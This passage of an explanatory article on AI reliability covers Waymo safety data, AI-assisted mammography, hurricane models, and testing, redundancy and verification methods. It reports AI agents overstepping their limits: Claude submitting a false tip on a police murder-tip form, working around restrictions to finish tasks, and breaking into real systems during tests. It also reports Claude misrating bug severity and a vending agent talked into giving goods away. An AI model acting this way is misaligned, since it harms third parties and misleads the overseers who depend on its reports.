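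Waymo's researchers build the human comparison from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a fleet's record counts only its own cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the rate of crashes would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

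The researchers then weight the human injury rate by where the taxis drive, which matters because the rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Finally, they raise the human rate to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police, which make up 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. The airbag figures also show an 82% reduction, without any such correction.

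The comparison still doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it is easier to beat than the record of a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed the age of the cars by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

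Critics also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked Waymo's crash record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even minor contact, so the institute's researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. For example, they counted every crash in which an airbag opened (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). By this measure, Waymo crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the one city where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures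 show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two analyses measure different things, so we can't tell whether the cars improved.

### The freeway ban

None of these Waymo figures covers freeways, which the company opened to passengers in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo taxis in the Bay Area drove through gaps in a row of cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet to change their software. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the filing described more than a dozen such incursions.

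Waymo resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

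Waymo's cars have had trouble with other unusual situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall in December 2025, after cars passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and a pause in Georgia and Texas in May 2026, after cars drove into flooded streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

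A self-driving fleet can have a low injury rate and still have a dangerous fault in construction zones. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't appear in crash statistics, and even a few collisions would hardly change the average. Suppose a fleet has 67 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and it also enters 20 construction zones and hits a worker in two of them. Its injury rate rises from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers falls from 82.2% to 81.7%. To judge the risk to workers, we need to know how often a car that reaches a closed lane drives into it. Nobody has published that rate for Waymo or for human drivers.

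The construction-zone fault also looks systematic. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, three did so in November, and the problem returned after a software update meant to fix it. Every Waymo car runs much the same software, so many cars can make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones is usually the only one to do so.

Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in confusing situations. This does little good if a car hasn't recognised that the road is closed, because nothing then prompts it to request help. On 6 November, police stopped the car by blocking its path with several patrol cars. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers and can identify everything on the road, but often can't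 understand the context.

As a self-driving fleet grows, both its good average safety record and its failures become more visible. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, although its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Breast screening with a radiologist

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet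 study shows*. The software's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

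| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result just meets that standard. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

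The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save some lives, but some might never have done any harm, and a two-year follow-up is too short to tell which.

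The main risk is that the software gives a cancer a low score and the single radiologist also misses it. A radiologist still reads every scan but sees the software's highlights, so the two readings are not fully independent. If both miss a cancer, it may not be found until the woman notices a lump or returns for screening.

### A sepsis alarm and a chatbot for patients

Medical software can do much worse outside the setting where its makers tested it. A well-known example is a sepsis alarm from Epic, an American maker of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm used a statistical formula simpler than a deep network, but any system that learns from past patients can fail in the same way.

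Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis alarm, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The alarm missed 44 of those and went off for the other 22, and for about 159 patients who didn't have sepsis. Doctors and nurses were still watching for sepsis themselves, which limited the harm from missed cases, but they faced about seven false alarms for every correct one.

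A further problem with language models is that their performance depends on what users tell them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

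When given the full written cases, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Participants often left out symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually alongside others, and participants didn't always pick the right one. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

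All three models date from 2024. Current models are far more capable and may be better at asking for missing details, but the older models' high scores on the written cases did not predict how badly they would do with users. A hospital that plans to offer a chatbot to patients therefore has to test it with patients. A patient who relies on bad advice at home has no second reader to catch it, unlike a woman in the Swedish trial.

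### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind speed of each storm every six hours, for times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with their best reconstruction of what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

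The baseline for a storm's path is a simple program that uses the storm's recent motion and the history of past storms, but no data on the current atmosphere. In 2025 the center's 48-hour forecasts for the Atlantic were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, with a skill of 72%, which means the baseline's average error was about 190 nautical miles. Comparing forecasts with the baseline keeps an easy season from making a forecaster look good, because the baseline's error would also be small.

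Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model can produce 1,000 possible futures for a storm. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). In 2025 it predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did better from two to five days ahead.

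DeepMind's model increased its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through 6 September, the model's errors in predicting storms' paths were up to 30% smaller than the center's at five days. The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a weighted blend of several models did better than both. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October and only one all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the September figures for hurricanes come entirely from the Pacific. The Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, added to the model's reputation. Conventional models at first showed it heading for Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026)).

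These results don't show that forecasters are unnecessary. The center's staff see the model's output before they issue the official forecast, and partly base it on that output. They also give up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady, because officials can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path shifted far more than the official one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast settled on the right path sooner.

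An AI model can also be good at predicting a storm's path and bad at predicting its strength, as the experiment with strong cyclones removed from the training data showed. In the 2025 season, the European weather centre's AI model predicted paths very well but predicted strength worse than the simple baseline did. Forecasters score the models continually, so they knew about this weakness and could ignore the strength forecasts. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

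The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) explains that physics-based models protect against a miss by AI models because they make different kinds of error. If two models each have a typical error of 100 miles and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 71 miles. That figure rises to 87 miles if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 100 if they are identical. The errors of AI and physics-based models are probably not fully independent, because the AI models learned from weather records that physics-based models helped to produce. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) adds that hurricane specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. If a forecast five days ahead is wrong, they have about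 20 chances to correct it before the storm arrives.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, on 18 July, the company had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description.

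Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A list of forbidden actions will always be incomplete when the agent can end up on any website. A rule that allowed only reading, except on named sites, would have prevented Claude from submitting the police form without anyone having to anticipate it.

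In other cases Claude did have a relevant restriction. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submission. Anthropic classes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Reinforcement learning that rewards only completed tasks could plausibly encourage this, though Anthropic has not shown that it did.

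The police never acted on the tip because their email system had marked it as spam, and they haven't explained why it did. They also treat every tip as a lead to check, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, so a detective would probably have looked for other evidence before acting on it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the incident through its own checks and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

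Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact, but its report doesn't include how many actions the agents took, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. There is also no human comparison, such as how often contractors doing the same work submit forms they shouldn't. Anthropic's earlier review, from July, is slightly more informative. It covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 records. Only tests with a working internet connection could have led to a break-in, so if some tests had none, the rate among the connected tests must have been higher.

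### What the good records have in common

The four uses differ in how soon people learn of an error, how varied the inputs are, whether anyone can undo the harm, and what happens when the system fails:

| | When an error comes to light | Range of inputs | Can anyone undo the harm? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | At once for a crash; an incursion may need a witness | Wide, but on mapped roads in chosen cities | Not a serious injury | Remote staff, if the car asks for help |
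| Breast screening | Up to two years later | One kind of image | Only partly, if treatment starts late | At least one radiologist |
| Hurricane forecasts | Within hours or days | Standard weather measurements | Often, if a new forecast comes before landfall | Physics-based models and forecasters |
| Web agents | After 72 days in Philadelphia | Any website | Sometimes | Whatever checks the website's owner has |

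The evidence is strongest that reliability depends on the range of inputs. The Oxford trial used the same models and medical cases throughout, and results were much worse when members of the public described the cases and interpreted the replies. Waymo's contrast between city streets and freeways is weaker evidence, because freeways also involve higher speeds and the cars had driven far fewer miles on them.

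The system that succeeded in the Swedish trial included a radiologist as a fallback. The trial therefore supports using the software with a radiologist, but no group used the software alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologist contributed. For hurricanes, Cangialosi and colleagues measured one benefit of human judgement. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the main models and blends, and were at least about as accurate. DeepMind's model has since become more accurate than the official forecast at predicting hurricane paths, so the main value of human forecasters as a fallback is now in keeping forecasts steady and protecting against an occasional large error.

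Frequent feedback could explain the contrast between hurricane models and web agents, but the two differ in almost every other way. Breast screening is a counterexample because it had good results even though some errors took two years to appear. The researchers made up for the slow feedback by running a large trial and waiting for the outcome.

Whether a failure can be undone affects how much damage it does more than how often failures happen. Waymo has a good record on city streets even though nobody can undo a fatal crash, perhaps because the danger led the company and its regulators to demand more testing before launch. Waymo also chooses where its cars go, and none of the cities in its analysis gets much snow, so the 82% figure covers almost no driving on snowy roads. Anthropic's test, by contrast, sent an agent to web pages picked at random.

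## How reliability is engineered and demonstrated

Rare failures take an enormous amount of testing to measure. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is still too few to compare deaths separately. Engineers therefore combine testing with other methods that catch failures, limit their harm, or prove that some cannot happen.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

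Suppose a system fails at a rate of p, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

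To have a good chance of passing such a test, a system has to be much more reliable than required. One that just meets a requirement of one failure per million trials has only a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure. A system ten times as reliable has a 74% chance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

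The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so a million runs of the same 100 tasks provide little evidence about reliability on other tasks.

Testers can save effort by concentrating on hard cases, a method reliability engineers call accelerated testing. Suppose a driverless car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, and its maker wants it to enter closed lanes less than once in a million miles, so it must enter fewer than one in 100 of the closed lanes it meets. Three million miles of ordinary driving would include about 300 closures. Staging 300 closures on a test track gives the same evidence about this fault, provided they are as varied as real ones. The method works only for hazards that someone has thought of.

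### Why an update weakens the evidence

Test results apply to the system tested, under the conditions of the test. Pan and colleagues therefore want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, and to retest whatever the change affects. In a submission to the US government, researchers at Princeton University also recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals, because a newer model is not always more reliable than the one it replaces.

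Frequent updates limit how much evidence of reliability a firm can gather. If an agent handles 100,000 requests a month and its provider updates the model every month, the firm cannot show that any single version's failure rate is below about one in 33,000, even if the agent never fails. To count the records of earlier versions, the firm has to assume that the updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged. It can test this by rerunning old cases, but 10,000 reruns without a new failure show only that the update broke fewer than 0.03% of such cases.

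Evidence also loses value when the system stays the same but its users or surroundings change, as in any distribution shift.

### When two checkers are better than one

Redundancy means having a second system do or check the same work, so that a failure gets through only if both are wrong. If two checkers each err with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, they err together with probability

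p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same cases mislead both. At p = 1%:

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both err | Improvement over one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1% | None |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of failures that get through. A correlation of 0.42, which researchers measured between leading models from different companies acting as judges of answers, would leave a failure rate of 0.43%. Agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, and Pan and colleagues warn that this makes it invalid to multiply their separate failure rates.

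A second checker therefore helps most if it works differently from the first. One example is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The checker also follows fixed logical rules, so it has little in common with the AI models whose proofs it checks. In November 2026, it confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis of about 17 million lines.

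Most work has no such checker. A firm that pairs two language models, or a model and a person, has to measure how often both are wrong on the same cases. Requiring both to approve also blocks more good work. If each wrongly rejects 2% of good answers, independently of the other, the pair rejects about 4%.

### Limiting what a system can do

Limiting a system's range of use makes test results more relevant, because developers can test the kinds of cases they allow. Waymo does this by choosing which roads its cars use. But the limit must be enforceable. For example, a rule that a car must stay off closed roads works only if the car can recognise that a road is closed.

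Limits on an agent's permissions are easier to enforce because ordinary software can apply them. Pan and colleagues advise firms to describe an agent's work as carefully as they would for a junior operator, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted program. They want separate software to enforce the restrictions so that the agent can't waive them. If a payments system blocks refunds above $50, for example, the agent can still approve refunds wrongly, but each mistake costs at most $50. An agent able to issue 10,000 refunds a day could still lose $500,000, so the firm also needs a daily limit.

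A firm can tolerate a higher failure rate when an agent's actions are reversible. If a database agent saves one minute with each correct action and each mistake takes 1,000 minutes to repair, it breaks even at a failure rate of about 0.1%. An undo function that cut the repair time to five minutes would raise the break-even rate to about 17%. The Princeton University researchers consider such functions especially important where nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect.

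An undo function works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Many systems keep deleted files for 30 days, but Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret, even if they notice it immediately.

### What human review adds

A human reviewer is a second checker, so the redundancy formula also applies here. If the reviewer and the system work from the same blurred photograph or incomplete form, their errors are likely to be correlated. Seeing the system's answer first adds to the correlation, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions (automation bias). Reviewers can avoid this by writing down their own answer first, but that takes about as long as doing the work without AI.

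Review also gets harder as a system improves, because reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to stay alert. Someone who has approved 2,000 documents in a row may barely read the next one. A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors and the system errs in 2% of cases, about 0.4% of all cases will contain an error that reviewers miss, assuming that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

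Another limit is that AI can produce work much faster than people can check it, as has happened with software flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that people had never checked most of the bugs found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In a group of 27 bugs, the model had rated 13 as more serious than they were and one as less serious. A security team that used the model's ratings to decide what to review first would have spent time on the wrong bugs.

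### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody tested for, but only after they have happened. To show how often a system fails, it must count uses as well as failures. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include the number of miles driven, hours worked or tool calls made, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. The Princeton University researchers propose a shared reporting system for AI agents, modelled on the one American aviation staff use to report incidents anonymously.

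A firm that grades only a small sample of its assistant's answers will be slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the firm has people grade 100 answers a week. It would expect two errors a week instead of one, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm needs roughly 900 graded answers, which takes nine weeks. Grading more answers each week, or choosing those most likely to be wrong, would shorten the delay.

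### Staged release in Utah's acne pilot

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users and close supervision, then adds users and reduces supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a patient's first acne prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

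In a Utah pilot, patients answer a medical questionnaire and scan their face with an app. The software scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), it can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that the software refers patients to a physician if it isn't confident enough to recommend a treatment. This safeguard depends on discrimination, meaning that the software must be less confident when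 it is wrong than when it is right, because it doesn't refer patients when it is confident in a mistaken choice.

The rule of three shows what each stage can establish if the physicians find no serious errors:

| Stage | Physician review | Upper bound on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes out | 3% |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, afterwards | 0.6% |
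| Everyone after the 500th | A sample | 0.3%, once the sample reaches 500 |

These bounds assume that the physicians catch every serious error and that Nolla doesn't change the software. An upper bound of 0.6% may be good enough for mild creams but would be far too high for a drug that can kill. Nolla wants its AI to handle a much wider range of medical decisions, and good results with acne creams would be weak evidence about those.

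News reports disagree about the last stage. KDXU reports that physicians check a sample every week, while HealthDay reports that they check at least 10% of prescriptions every month. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them contain a serious error. A 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. After ten months, the chance of having caught at least one error rises to 88%, but by then 20 patients have received a bad prescription. Patients may notice some errors themselves, and Nolla has to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

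Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal test cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some of those disagreements will be matters of judgement, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams. Nolla must also report how often its AI and the reviewing physicians agree during the pilot. That figure may overstate the AI's accuracy, because the physicians see its recommendation and work from the same photographs.

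A stage is most useful if its results decide whether the next one begins. In two other health pilots that Utah approved at the same time, the companies need regulators' written approval before they can reduce human oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months. It sets aside certain licensing rules but does not endorse the technology, and patients who are physically harmed can still sue. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that an AI practising medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as a doctor, and doubts that it can.

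### What a formal proof covers

Testing can't cover every input even for a small program. One that reads eight bytes has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A formal proof covers them all by logic. Suppose a program goes through a list of n items, starting at position 0 and adding 1 each time, and stops when it reaches n. The position is never below 0 because it starts there and only increases, and the program reads an item only when the position is below n. It therefore never reads outside the list, whatever n is.

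Proofs about real programs are much longer. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude automated such work in a project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. For example, it proved that certain programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

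The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project went through these steps:

1. Claude turned each fuzz test into a specification, an exact statement of what must never happen.
2. It wrote a proof that the compiled program meets the specification. The compiled program is the machine code that a processor runs, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler, which translates the source code, being free of bugs.
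3. Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, accepted or rejected the proof.
4. Where a bug made the proof impossible, Claude corrected the program and wrote a proof for the new version.

RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes some of the bugs that tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzz tests usually use small inputs, so they were unlikely to trigger it.

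Readers can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. But each proof covers only the program that Claude wrote or corrected, so Claude's next program needs its own. A proof also gives no assurance about Claude's advice on an invoice.

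The guarantee also depends on the specification and the stated assumptions. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover 239 entry points, where other software can call a library. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor (RISC-V), in a simplified model of Linux. A program can still give wrong answers if its specification only forbids crashes.

A verified compression program illustrates both limits. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes quotes one of the program's main theorems, that compressing any data below one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times with generated inputs. It found no memory flaws in the verified code but found a bug in the runtime, the underlying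 software that the proof assumed to be correct.

Some projects prove things about a model of a program instead of the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite part of the company's software in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not evidence that the software is correct, because the formal version may differ from the real one. They work for a verification firm, so they have an interest in the human work that remains, but Metz similarly writes in *Cyber Defence*, in *The New York Times*, that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

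Writing the specification is also the main obstacle to proving that a neural network is right, because nobody can write down in logic which pictures show a deer or which legal advice is sound. Developers can, however, prove properties of the ordinary software around a network. The program that blocks refunds above $50 is short and has an exact specification, so a proof could guarantee the limit (under its assumptions) even if the agent is unreliable or under attack.

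### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that directly require AI systems to be reliable. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, in the courts or as safety components of regulated products. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

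These obligations do not yet apply to high-risk systems. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that Article 15 of the EU AI Act suits image classifiers and credit scoring better than agents. Accuracy requires a right answer, and there may not be one when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. Consistency has the same problem, because it usually means that accuracy varies little over time. They consider robustness the most suitable of the three requirements, but they think the Act defines it too narrowly, mainly as resilience to technical faults, when an agent that pursues its goal in an unintended way may have no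 such fault.

The main example is Claude running an office vending machine for Anthropic. At *The Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A backup copy of the agent would not have prevented this, because it would have been just as easy to talk into a bad deal. A spending limit or a requirement for a manager's approval would have helped, but the firms that deploy agents decide whether to adopt such measures, and the Act requires them to do little beyond monitoring and keeping logs.

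The Act can be read more broadly. Article 15 also covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people or other systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that regulators could use this to demand resilience when several agents interact. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. How much the Act will require for agents therefore depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret it.

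The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical-device manufacturers seek approval for future updates in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its product, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm could plan to retrain it every year on new patients and release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. This approach is harder to apply to a device built on another company's general model, because the device maker doesn't know what the next update to that model will change.

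UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. The standard lists topics the argument must cover but lets developers choose the tests and pass marks. It also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that show, after launch, whether the claims still hold.

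A safety case can expose a problem that average crash rates hide. Suppose a developer claims that its taxis are safe around roadworks because they recognise closed lanes, and cites 300 successful test-track runs. If seven taxis then drive into a closure on one day, the claim is wrong, even if nobody is hurt and the injury rate stays the same. The developer has to correct the fault and gather new evidence, or keep its taxis away from roadworks. How well this works depends on how honestly the developer writes the claims and how closely the assessor checks them. A vague claim that the taxis "handle roadworks appropriately" would be much harder to disprove.
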